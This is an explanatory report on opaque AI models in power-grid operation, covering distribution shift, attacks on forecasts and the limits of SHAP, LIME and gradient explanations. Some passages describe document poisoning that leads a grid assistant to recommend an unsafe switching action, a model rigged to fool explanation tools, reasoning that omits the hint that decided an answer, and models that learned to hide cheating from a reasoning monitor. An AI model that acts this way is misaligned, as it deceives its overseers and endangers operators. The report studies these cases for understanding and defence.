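Distribution shift is a change that makes operating data differ from the data used to train or test the model. Infrastructure operators often cause it. Suppose the line in the toy network has a limit of 400 MW and carries 360 MW, so its loading is 0.9. With wind at 0.6 of supply, the score is 1.3 and the alarm sounds. The operator then upgrades the line to 500 MW. Its true loading is now 0.72 and the score should be 2 × 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.76, but if nobody updates the limit used to calculate loading, the network will keep raising false alarms. If the line's limit had fallen instead, the network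 could have failed to raise an alarm when one was needed.

An engineer can fix the toy model by changing its limit from 400 to 500. A large network that learned from raw power flows may have no single number to change, because training has spread the effect of the old limit across its weights. The usual remedy is to retrain the network, but the upgraded line has no operating data yet, so the operator can either simulate some or wait for it. Meanwhile, the operator does not know which of the network's other outputs depended on the old limit.

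Switzerland may be going through a larger shift. Swiss electricity suppliers and traders belong to "balance groups", which pay when their actual supply and demand differ from their schedules. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) sets out a new pricing rule that was due to start on 1 January 2026. When the whole grid is short of power, a group that is also short pays a price *A* for each missing megawatt-hour, and a group with a surplus receives the same price:

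A = max(P_fast, P_slow)

The two terms are the average prices of the fast and slow balancing energy that Swissgrid has activated. If these are €200 and €120, *A* is €200, which gives groups a good reason to have surplus power. The rules now let them deliberately run a surplus or shortfall, within limits.

Swissgrid's autopilot entered service in 2025, before groups had this incentive, so its original training data came from a market that behaved differently. Its choices also help set the price that groups respond to, and their responses change the imbalance it has to forecast. The system could oscillate like the wind farms in the earlier example, so Swissgrid advised groups to adjust in small steps. The agenda for the same meeting lists a talk on the challenges of the "Optimizer under Stress". This evidence doesn't show that the autopilot has performed worse since January. Swissgrid develops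 it continuously and may well have retrained it.

Major emergencies are an extreme form of distribution shift. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI built for uncertainty that statistics can describe will struggle with cascading failures that go beyond its training assumptions. Hydro-Québec's heatwave showed that older models can do worse on an unusual day. The records do contain other hot days similar to a heatwave, but they may include nothing like a cascading blackout.

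### Tampering with the inputs

Attackers may be able to use adversarial examples against a power grid without breaking into a control room, as Chen, Tan and Zhang showed in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Demand forecasts depend on the weather, and many utilities get their weather data online. By changing only the temperatures in that data, the researchers pushed standard forecasting models towards predictions that were too high or too low, without needing to know how the models worked. In their simulations, the false forecasts raised costs and could force the operator to cut off customers.

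Forecasts are often somewhat wrong, so staff might mistake the effects of an attack for ordinary error. Running an older model in parallel would not necessarily help, because both models might receive the same false temperatures. After discovering the attack, the operator would need to rerun old forecasts with the correct weather to see which ones the attacker had changed. It could do that only if it had kept the original inputs and the exact version of the model.

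Attackers can also mislead language models by tampering with the documents they draw on. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a grid operator uses a vendor's assistant that reads manuals and incident reports. An attacker alters one of these sources, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe, and a tired employee accepts it. Other tools may reuse the false information, which makes the damage harder to contain. The scenario is hypothetical, but systems that look up procedures for staff already exist.

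### Updates from the vendor

A vendor can change a model's behaviour without meaning any harm. Suppose an update to the toy network changes its formula from 2h₁ + h₂ to 1.8h₁ + h₂. At a loading of 0.9 and a wind share of 0.6, the score falls from 1.3 to 1.2 and the alarm still sounds. At the same loading but a wind share of 0.3, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.96 and the alarm no longer sounds, but an operator who tested only the first case would miss this and approve the update.

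Anyone who compared the two formulas would notice the changed number. But retraining a large network can change nearly all of its weights, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about which alarms have disappeared by comparing them. To find out, she has to run both versions on many past cases, but the vendor may not have told her about the update or may have already withdrawn the old version.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured such changes in commercial language models. They asked two versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. An operator whose procedures relied on that instruction could suddenly have had the same problem.

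A bad update to ordinary software can also go unnoticed for months. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage of 11 November 2026 partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. Microsoft could look for a faulty piece of code, but a neural network that has become worse at recognising one kind of emergency may contain no faulty piece to find.

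The speakers on the panel Khuhro describes were wary of such changes. They wanted staff feedback to guide development, and they opposed continuously retraining a model on live grid data because an operator needs to test each version and reproduce its results.

### How many failures have opaque models caused?

There is no reliable public count of infrastructure failures caused by opaque models. None of the grid systems in the table has a confirmed failure of this kind, but that is weak evidence of safety, because most public information about them comes from their operators and suppliers. Official inquiries have not blamed a neural network for any of the best-known blackouts of the past 25 years. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern US and Canada involved a fault in conventional software, which silenced alarms in an Ohio control room.

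The closest well-documented case involves an experimental car rather than an infrastructure service. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The model was only one of several things that went wrong. The investigators also found that the software's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and they named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause.

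Failures caused by neural networks could easily go unnoticed, because investigators won't test a model unless they suspect it. If a model's poor forecast leaves a grid short of power, the official cause may be "unexpected demand", and a crack that a model missed may be recorded as equipment failure.

People can also blame AI without evidence, as many did in November 2026. After Microsoft's outage, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration on 13 November grounded flights across the US for more than four hours, the longest stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and the next day Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems too. In the headline of Marcus (2026), *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that AI "appears to be partly responsible".

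The government and most of the companies involved said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own outage. AI did have an indirect role at the NSA, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. It had helped find security flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and the director of national intelligence said some NSA systems failed to restart after engineers patched the flaws. This is a plausible way for AI to contribute to an outage, but it does not involve an opaque model making a bad infrastructure decision.

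### Is adoption outrunning safeguards?

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) give a broader warning in *Load-Bearing*, published in December by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. They argue that critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The authors expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to intervene when it fails. AI also depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure could spread in either direction. They want operators and governments to act now, before bad choices become too expensive to undo.

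The comparison with the internet is persuasive about cost, since OT systems last so long and are hard to change, but less persuasive about speed. Showing that adoption is outpacing safeguards would require measuring both, and the Kearney figure suggests that most energy projects have stalled. Swissgrid, however, took only months to turn an advisory system into an automated one. The warning about speed is more convincing for the few systems that reach operation than for the industry as a whole.

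Others agree that safeguards are lacking. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, writes that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring the security of their equipment, though his company, Dragos, sells such monitoring. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), who have no such product to sell, surveyed AI agents in four fields, including power and communication networks, in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. They found the same gaps in each field: no safety guarantees under distribution shift or attack, no standard tests of trustworthiness, little formal verification or monitoring during operation, and inadequate human oversight. Their survey covers proposed systems as well as working ones, so it is better evidence about the state of the engineering than about what is running on the grid. Regulators have little data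 of their own, although New York decided in September 2026 to start monitoring how its utilities use AI (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*).

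## Can an opaque model's decision be explained afterwards?

An operator that already has a black-box model can apply a post-hoc explanation method to it. Most of these methods produce an attribution, a list of numbers for how much each input contributed to one output. They do not change the model, and many work on any type of model, so a vendor can add one to a finished product. But there are several reasonable ways to calculate the numbers, and different calculations can attribute the same alarm to different causes.

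### Gradient maps

The simplest method measures how fast the output changes when one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. This rate is the gradient. At a loading of 0.9 and a wind share of 0.6, both hidden units of the toy network are above zero, so its formula reduces to r = 3a + b − 2. The gradient is 3 for loading and 1 for wind, so an extra 0.01 of loading adds 0.03 to the score and an extra 0.01 of wind adds 0.01.

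For a photograph, software calculates each pixel's gradient and displays the results as a gradient map, a type of saliency map. An engineer checking a network that detects cracked insulators would hope to see the map highlight the crack, and would worry if it highlighted the sky.

A gradient describes a model only near one input. With loading still at 0.9 but wind at 0.05, the first hidden unit is at zero, the formula becomes a − b, and extra wind *lowers* the score. The engineer could not tell this from the numbers 3 and 1.

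### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, looks at a wider neighbourhood. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the black-box model on each and fits a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to the results. Copies close to the original count for more. The weights of the simple model are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the method as a search for the simple model *g* that minimises

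Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the black-box model, each x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is larger for copies nearer the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

LIME would recover the toy network's local formula, 3a + b − 2, close to the alarm at (0.9, 0.6). It does worse where the network's slope changes. Suppose loading is 0.9 and wind is 0.1, which gives a score of 0.8. The score rises to 0.9 if wind either falls to zero or rises to 0.2. The best-fitting straight line for these three points is flat, so LIME would give wind a weight of zero, although a change in either direction raises the risk score.

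### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the economist Lloyd Shapley's work in the 1950s on how to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. To use them on a model, one chooses a baseline, a set of ordinary input values for comparison. One then switches the inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, and notes how much the output moves at each switch. Because the order can matter, each input's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

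φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input *j*. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*, which is always one half when there are two inputs.

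The table gives the toy network's score for every combination it needs to explain the alarm at (0.9, 0.6), using two different baselines.

| Inputs at their real values | Baseline: loading 0.5, wind 0.2 | Baseline: loading 0.8, wind 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Loading only | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wind only | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With the baseline (0.5, 0.2), loading adds 0.6 if it switches first (0.9 − 0.3) and 1.1 if it switches second (1.3 − 0.2), so its Shapley value is 0.85. Wind's Shapley value is 0.15, the average of −0.1 and 0.4, so loading looks like the main cause. The two values add up to 1.0, the difference between the alarm's score and the baseline's.

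With the baseline (0.8, 0.1), loading gets 0.2 (the average of 0.1 and 0.3) and wind gets 0.4 (the average of 0.3 and 0.5). Wind is now the main cause, although the network, the inputs and the alarm have not changed.

Both calculations are correct. One explains why the score is higher than on a quiet day with some wind, and the other explains why it is higher than on a busy day with almost no wind. A control-room display that reads "main cause: wind" is incomplete unless it also shows which kind of day was used for comparison.

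SHAP, the best-known software for the job, usually averages over a sample of past records instead of using a single baseline. Somebody still has to choose those records, although the choice is less visible, and a sample from January could give a different main cause from a sample from July. A model with 66 inputs also has about 74 billion billion combinations of inputs, too many to evaluate, so general-purpose SHAP tools estimate the values from a small selection. Models built from decision trees have a fast, exact algorithm. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) attributes SHAP's current popularity in solar forecasting partly to this algorithm.

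### Explaining the frequency of Europe's grids

Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2021), in *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI*, used SHAP to explain models that predict how stable a grid's frequency will be. Europe's grids run at 50 Hz. The frequency drops when there is too little power and rises when there is too much, and large deviations can lead to blackouts. The researchers trained the models on hourly data for 2015 to 2019 from three separate grids (continental Europe, the Nordic countries and Great Britain), using 66 inputs such as demand, prices, forecast errors and "ramps", meaning changes in output from one hour to the next. The models predicted four measures of stability, including the largest deviation in each hour and how fast the frequency changed as the hour began. They were boosted decision trees and are just as hard to interpret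 as neural networks.

The models accounted for far more of the variation than a simple forecast based on the time of day. Their R², which measures this share, was up to 3.2 times as high in continental Europe, 6.9 times as high in the Nordic grid and 14.7 times as high in Britain. The most important inputs, identified using SHAP, differed between the grids. For large deviations, ramps in demand mattered most in continental Europe and forecast errors mattered most in the Nordic grid, while wind power was among the leading inputs in Britain.

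Kruse and colleagues also checked these results against physics. Some power plants change their output quickly and others slowly. According to SHAP, fast plants pushed the frequency in the same direction as their change in output, and slow plants had the opposite effect. For nuclear power in continental Europe, SHAP gave the sign expected of a slow plant, while a plain correlation gave the wrong sign. The one exception was British gas plants, which are fast but looked slow. The researchers attributed this to the plants' role in balancing the grid, where operators call on them in response to changes in frequency. That is plausible, but it also shows how easily an attribution can reverse cause and effect. The researchers say that SHAP only suggests causes, which experts or experiments must then confirm.

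*Probabilistic and Explainable Machine Learning for Tabular Power Grid Data* (Nikoltchovska, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with a neural network and newer records, from 2020 to 2023, for continental Europe and the Nordic countries. The team includes one of the original researchers. Neither type of model was clearly better. For the speed of frequency changes in the Nordic grid, the boosted trees had an R² of 0.354 and the network 0.313, while the network was well ahead on one measure in continental Europe. Ramps and forecast errors again came out as the main influences. It is reassuring that this finding held when the years changed and a different kind of model was added.

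A change in the electricity market provided better evidence on whether ramps cause the deviations. Until late 2025, Europeans traded most day-ahead power in one-hour blocks, so many plants changed their output together on the hour while demand moved smoothly. On 1 October 2025 the market switched to 15-minute blocks. This made the steps smaller, which should shrink the deviations if ramps cause them. Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) compared the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024 in *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations*. The time the frequency spent at least 0.075 Hz too high fell from 2.23 hours to 0.61, and the time it spent at least 0.075 Hz too low fell from 3.49 hours to 1.70.

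Other things may have changed between the two years. Engineers had also blamed hourly trading since at least 2009, so SHAP recovered a known cause. The result is about the grid, but an operator deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know about the model. An attribution can be right about the world and still misrepresent how a particular model computes its output.

### Does the explanation depend on the model?

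One way to test an explanation method is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. It reached over 95% accuracy on those pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

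Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values, hardly changed when the weights became random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a neural network. A sharp outline of a cracked insulator would therefore look convincing even if the network had learned nothing about cracks.

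Researchers have since corrected part of this result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains a single object, almost any map will outline it. When the pictures had two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. The randomisation test can still only rule methods out. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it a necessary condition, and a method that passes may be wrong about a particular alarm.

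### Do the methods agree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets of court records, loans, news articles and photographs.

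The explanation methods disagreed most on text. When the researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same place less than 10% of the time. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement seems to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model, so it could be a problem for systems with a thousand sensors.

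In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. The toy network's gradient is three times as large for loading as for wind, yet wind has the larger Shapley value against one baseline, and both results are correct. The danger is that someone picks the result that suits them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That would make the explanations somewhat less confusing for users, but two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

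### Can a vendor fake an explanation?

LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, which often look nothing like real data. Slack and colleagues used this difference to hide how a model makes decisions. They took a model that classified defendants as high-risk purely by race and added a detector that predicted whether an input was real or artificial. The combined model used race for real people and a harmless, irrelevant factor for artificial inputs.

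On the court data, LIME ranked the harmless factor as the most important in every test case. SHAP was harder to fool, but race no longer ranked first in 84% of cases. Fooling SHAP also changed some of the model's real decisions, and the combined model matched the original on only 91% of real cases in the court data and 75% in another dataset. A vendor could use the same trick to conceal that its expensive pump-failure model uses only the pump's age. Researchers have proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), but a regulator should not treat a vendor's attribution as proof that a model doesn't use a particular factor.

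Artificial inputs can also mislead people when nobody intends to deceive. If SHAP replaces the hour of the day but keeps the solar output, it may test the model on full sunshine at midnight. The training data contains no such case, so the network could give almost any output, which SHAP then averages into its explanation.

### What the mathematics rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these problems have no general solution. The theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A complete method assigns the inputs numbers that add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline. A linear method treats each input separately if the model does too. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to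 the input.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. The theorem states that, for any rule the user applies to the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the worst-case chances of being right when one answer is true and when the other is. Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both and does equally well.

A model with a single input shows why. Suppose the score is 0.3 at a baseline loading of 0.5 and 1.3 at the actual loading of 0.9. Any complete method must then attribute 1.0, the difference between the scores, to loading. In one model, the score climbs steadily between the two points. In another, it climbs to 1.5 at a loading of 0.8 and then falls to 1.3 at 0.9. Both models receive the same attribution, but reducing the loading slightly from 0.9 lowers the score in the first and raises it in the second.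 A neural network of moderate size can produce either pattern.

This result concerns the worst case, which real networks might not reach, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which way to move an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none of the methods did on images.

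They propose asking a precise question and running the model until the answer is clear. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether small changes in ten inputs affect an output, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the inputs do. A computer can run a network of two million weights that many times in seconds or minutes.

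Control-room staff can learn something more useful than any attribution by running the toy network a few times. If wind stays at 0.6, the alarm clears once loading drops below 0.8. If loading stays at 0.9, it clears once wind drops below 0.3. These statements are true for any choice of baseline, but they do not explain why the network has those thresholds or show whether it should. With hundreds of inputs that can all change together, there are also too many combinations to run, so someone has to decide which are worth testing.

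Correlated inputs cause a further problem. Two pressure sensors at either end of a short pipe, for example, almost always give the same reading. One training run may produce a network that relies on the upstream sensor, and the next an equally accurate network that relies on the downstream one, so a ranking of inputs that is faithful to each network will flip when the vendor retrains. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (able to put every pair of inputs in order) at once. Infrastructure data contain many such pairs, and the honest course is to report them as tied.

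### What later work has repaired

Some of the faults came from approximations, and better engineering has removed them. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that learns during training to forecast with some of its inputs missing. To calculate a Shapley value, the software can therefore leave an input out instead of filling in a value that may be impossible, such as sunshine at midnight. In a test on electricity demand in the area of TransnetBW, a German grid operator, an explanation took 0.6 seconds, against 484 seconds for a standard SHAP tool on a similar network. The forecast error was only about 1% higher (266 MW against 263 MW).

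Hertel and colleagues also generated artificial demand data from their own formula, so they knew how much each input mattered. Their method came close to the true values, except that it underestimated the importance of the month, while the standard tools were noticeably off for important inputs such as past demand. This is a stronger test than asking experts whether an explanation looks sensible. But it still compares the explanation with the data rather than with the network's workings, and a network can fit data well without using the formula that produced them.

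Other researchers have added simple checks. In *Analyzing deterministic and stochastic influences on the power grid frequency dynamics* (2025), Drewnick, Wen and colleagues gave their models an extra input of random noise. Any real input that ranks below the noise is useless as an explanation. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) redraws the sample of background records 20 times to test whether the ranking of inputs holds. Such checks can expose a bad explanation before anyone acts on it. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), for instance, the SHAP values for an energy network were highly sensitive to small changes in its inputs, while those for fault-detection models were stable.

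No repair has removed the need to choose a comparison, or told apart two inputs that always move together.

### Can a language model explain itself?

A person can ask a language model for its reasons, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is useful only if it reflects what actually determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models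 are old and the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the experiment shows that fluent, relevant reasoning can leave out the deciding factor. If a grid assistant recommends a switching action because of one sentence in an outdated manual, its reasoning may not mention the manual.

A model's written reasoning can still help reveal misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. When they penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good reason for an operator to stop and investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning does not show that the model behaved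 properly, especially if the developer has trained it to make its reasoning look good.

Some products combine the two approaches by having a language model turn SHAP values into sentences, as the 2026 energy framework does. The sentences are easier to read than a chart, but they have every fault of the SHAP values, and the language model can add mistakes.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations. Single hidden units rarely match a human concept, so researchers look for combinations of units, called features, that do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how its features influenced one another. They then tested their findings by altering features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas,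 the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

This is better evidence than an attribution, because the experimenters predicted what an intervention inside the model would do and then carried it out. It also let them check the model's own account. When Claude added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

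The technique gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Analyzing a short prompt could take hours of expert work, which is far too slow for a shift supervisor with a decision to make, although it might suit a developer or an accident inquiry. The technique also requires the model's weights, which an operator that rents a model over the internet does not have.

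A language-model agent's actions are often easier to check than its explanation of them. RTE's grid-study agents, for instance, can export a script that records what they did.

### When an imperfect explanation is good enough

An unreliable explanation can still be useful if someone tests it before acting on it. Debugging is the best example. If a gradient map suggests that a network for inspecting insulators relies on the sky in the image, an engineer can paste the same insulator onto a blue sky and run the network again. The test takes only ten minutes, and if the output changes, she has found a fault whether or not the map was faithful.

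*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* lists people in the energy sector who want different things from explanations. Modellers want to catch a model that has learned a quirk of the data, and plant owners want to know which conditions reduce their output. Both can check what an explanation suggests with a test or a site visit. The researchers who studied grid frequency could also follow up on their results, since an attribution that pointed to forecast errors gave Nordic operators something specific to investigate.

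The same publication also mentions control-room staff, who need to know why tomorrow's forecast is low before they commit reserves, and regulators, who want assurance that a model behaves sensibly. Both groups are in a harder position. Staff may not have time to test an explanation, and whether it would improve their decisions is a separate question. Regulators want to know about cases that nobody has looked at yet, and an attribution for one alarm can't give them that assurance. Even a thousand attributions that give the sky no weight don't prove that the network ignores it.

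## Could a model that people can read do the same job?

If the model that inspects insulators were a short list of rules, a regulator could read the list and see whether any rule depended on the sky. Such a model would need no post-hoc explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for using interpretable models wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

### Rudin's argument

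*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) claims that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful to a black-box model. If an explanation reproduced everything the model computes, nobody would need the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but compute them differently. Suppose a model predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again. An explanation could imitate it fairly well by using race, which is correlated with both, and would then wrongly suggest that the model uses race.

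Her second premise is that readable models are often just as accurate, at least when the data are in a table with meaningful columns. COMPAS, the secret score used in US courts, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate. Many people still assume that accuracy and readability conflict. DARPA's call for explainable AI proposals illustrated this supposed trade-off with a chart that had no units and no data behind it.

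Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should prefer readable models. She suggests banning black-box models for certain decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

The first premise is too strong for some explanations. "If wind stays at 0.6, the alarm clears once loading drops below 0.8" is exactly true of the toy network, although it leaves out most of what the network does. Rudin's objection works against explanations that stand in for a whole model, but not against narrow statements that someone has tested. Her argument therefore depends largely on the second premise. If the readable model is less accurate, an operator that chooses it may be accepting more missed alarms in return for alarms it can understand.

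### Why there may be a readable model to find

One dataset often supports many different models that are about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the collection of models being considered, L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra error the user will tolerate. If the best model is wrong on 100 of 2,000 recorded hours and the user tolerates one more percentage point of error, the set contains every model in F that is wrong on at most 120 hours.

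A large set of good models probably contains a simple one. We can picture each possible model as a point, with similar models close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within a certain small distance, and the set of good models is wide enough to contain a ball of that radius, then the set must contain a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the more separate balls fit into the set, the more simple models it contains. The argument fails if simple models cannot come close to the complicated ones.

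Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that noise tends to make the set large. Two manholes may have identical records, yet only one catches fire. No model can use those records to tell them apart, so a complicated model gains little from its extra detail. Recognizing a cracked insulator in a photograph involves no such noise, and Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate noise-free problems, including vision and language.

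An engineer can check whether a task has many models that perform well by training several very different kinds on the same data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that if they all perform about equally well, a simple model may do so too.

The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn from a readable model. Equally accurate models may use different inputs, so a readable one shows how it reaches its predictions but not necessarily why cables fail. Models that give the same predictions for past records may give different ones in an emergency unlike any in those records.

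### Trees, additive models and short formulas

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer. Wehenkel (1997) shows how software builds one in *Automatic Learning Applications to DSA*, using a simulated generator connected to a large grid. He labelled each operating state "secure" if the generator would stay in step with the grid after a short circuit lasting 155 milliseconds.

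The software tried many thresholds on two inputs, the generator's active and reactive power (reactive power helps maintain voltage). It scored each threshold from 0 to 1 by how well it separated 2,091 secure states from 909 insecure ones. The best test was whether active power exceeded 1,096 MW, which scored 0.36. The software then repeated the search within each resulting group, and stopped splitting a group when nearly all its states were of one kind or it was too small to split reliably. The finished tree had 18 tests and misclassified 2.3% of 2,000 new states.

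Growing a tree one test at a time can make it larger than necessary. Newer algorithms look for the whole tree that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth including. This search is much harder, but Rudin reports that one such algorithm solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Additive models, such as the one for pneumonia patients, add up a separate curve for each input. They cannot fully reproduce the toy network's score without a term that depends on wind and loading together. Raising wind's share from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to the score when loading is 0.9 but subtracts 0.1 when loading is 0.5, and a single curve for wind cannot do both.

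A sparse formula uses only a few inputs, often with whole-number weights that people can add up by hand. Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that fits the data. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used it to learn readable models of how occupied workspaces heat and cool.

Here is a three-test tree that approximates the toy network's alarm:

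- Is wind's share at least 0.6?
  - If yes, raise the alarm when loading is at least 0.7.
  - If no, raise the alarm when loading is at least 0.9.

A sparse formula for the same job is "raise the alarm when 3 × loading + wind is at least 3". The table compares both with the network.

| Loading | Wind's share | Network's score | Network | Tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.3 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
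| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.8 | No alarm | **Alarm** | No alarm |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.1 | Alarm | **No alarm** | Alarm |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.2 | Alarm | **No alarm** | **No alarm** |

If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tree disagrees with the network in about 6% of cases and misses 19% of the network's alarms. The formula disagrees in 2% of cases and misses 11% of the alarms, and all the missed alarms occur when wind's share is higher than loading.

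The tree does worse because each of its tests uses one input, so it can only draw a boundary in steps, while the network's boundary slopes. Halving the error takes roughly twice as many steps. For much the same reason, Wehenkel's tree needed 18 tests for only two inputs.

### What happened on grids

Researchers have used decision trees since the 1980s to judge whether a grid would survive a sudden fault. Simulating the fault is accurate but slow, while a tree gives an answer almost instantly. Wehenkel and Pavella (1994), in *Decision Tree Based Transient Stability Method*, tested such trees on France's high-voltage grid with engineers from Électricité de France. They simulated severe faults near a Normandy power station under 3,000 operating states. Trees with 15 to 30 nodes (tests and answers combined) and fewer than ten inputs misjudged only 1% to 2% of new states.

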